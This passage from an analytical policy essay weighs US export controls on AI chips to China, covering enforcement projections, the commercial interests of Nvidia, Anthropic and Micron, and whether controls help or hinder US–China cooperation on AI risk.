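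Chinese dependence on American chips is also useful as leverage only if the United States might restrict the supply, and each restriction gives Chinese buyers a reason to look elsewhere. The Internet Governance Project draws this point from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how governments use trade links as weapons. After the bans of 2019 and 2022, Chinese officials have little reason to believe that a new supply of American chips would last.

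### Does denial work if Chinese output grows quickly?

The case for tight controls is strongest over the next few years, before Chinese factories can replace most of what enforcement would take away. In Rhodium Group's model for 2030, strict enforcement raises the American lead in computing power from 5 times to 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly, but only from 3 times to 5 times if it grows quickly. Enforcement would still matter if production grew quickly, but it would not produce an overwhelming advantage.

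Anthropic considers rapid growth unlikely, citing an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. However, Huawei has since brought forward its next accelerator, and a country can raise its output quickly from a low base once it removes a bottleneck such as high-bandwidth memory.

National chip totals may also be the wrong measure. *Securing the AGI Laurel* (CSIS, 2025) argues that China needs only one developer with enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs, and that it could already gather 100,000. By 2030, a single leading model might need millions. If so, the controls would constrain China less in the short run than the totals imply, and more later, unless Chinese production or efficiency kept pace.

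Equipment and memory controls largely determine which of these outcomes occurs, because they limit how many accelerators China can make for itself. A government that tightened chip sales but let Chinese factories buy the tools they need would gain only a short delay in return for the lost sales. This supports at least part of the narrow approach, whatever one's view of chip controls. But restricting tools that Japanese or Chinese firms can replace mainly costs American toolmakers sales.

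### Who gains from each position?

Nvidia would sell more chips to China if Huang's view prevailed, although the immediate gain might be small while demand elsewhere is so strong.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to support controls. It competes with Chinese open models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). It also buys a lot of computing power, so chips that Nvidia can't send to China may become easier for Anthropic to get. A slowdown that preserved the current ranking of companies would benefit whichever one was ahead. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public.

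Anthropic has also given up some business. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms anywhere in the world, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on its behalf. This makes a purely commercial motive for its position less likely, though the lost sales may have been small compared with the value of weaker Chinese competition.

Micron, the American memory maker, has lobbied for the MATCH Act, which would restrict equipment sales to Chinese competitors such as CXMT. The Internet Governance Project attributes Congress's enthusiasm for controls to such lobbying. Micron's interest may help explain that bill, but it doesn't explain why senators from both parties oppose selling AI chips to China, since Nvidia, which sells those chips, has at least as much money to spend on lobbying. Chinese officials also have an interest in persuading Washington that controls are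 futile, because their companies would get better chips if the controls were lifted.

### Controls and cooperation over AI risk

Amodei thinks that one or two extra years before models reach dangerous levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time to make the models safe. Whether the United States could take that time alone depends on its lead:

remaining lead = present lead + extra delay from controls − American slowdown

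If China is eight months behind, a one-year American slowdown would put it four months ahead unless export controls delayed it by at least four months. A lead of 12 to 24 months would leave enough time for the slowdown. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would slow somewhat if those models stopped improving so quickly. But it explains why Amodei rejects a halt by the United States alone and would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

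Anthropic argues that a large lead also makes cooperation easier. In a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025.

Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead produces safer AI, and he warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation. One possible way to verify an agreement is to build monitoring into the chips, but monitoring in American chips won't cover China's AI if it runs on Chinese ones.

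Armstrong and colleagues model an AI race mathematically, with teams that can move faster by skipping safety work. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, which supports Anthropic's argument for export controls. But teams also take more risks when they care more about stopping a rival from winning. If controls increase both the American lead and the hostility between the two countries, the model doesn't establish which effect is larger.

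China's public reaction suggests that the hostility is real. Its commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. According to Stan, the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. State media published these responses, so they may partly be a negotiating position.

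Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to restrict trade unless China agrees to a mutual slowdown. Washington would therefore have to be willing to hold back or lift some export controls if China complied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants to negotiate over safety while "holding the line on export controls", which leaves Washington with less to offer China in return.

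Limited cooperation has survived the controls so far. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the two countries' leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI in Shenzhen on the day the rule on rented chips took effect. These steps require little of either government. A verified limit on training would require each to let the other check how its most valuable data centres are being used, and neither has agreed to that.
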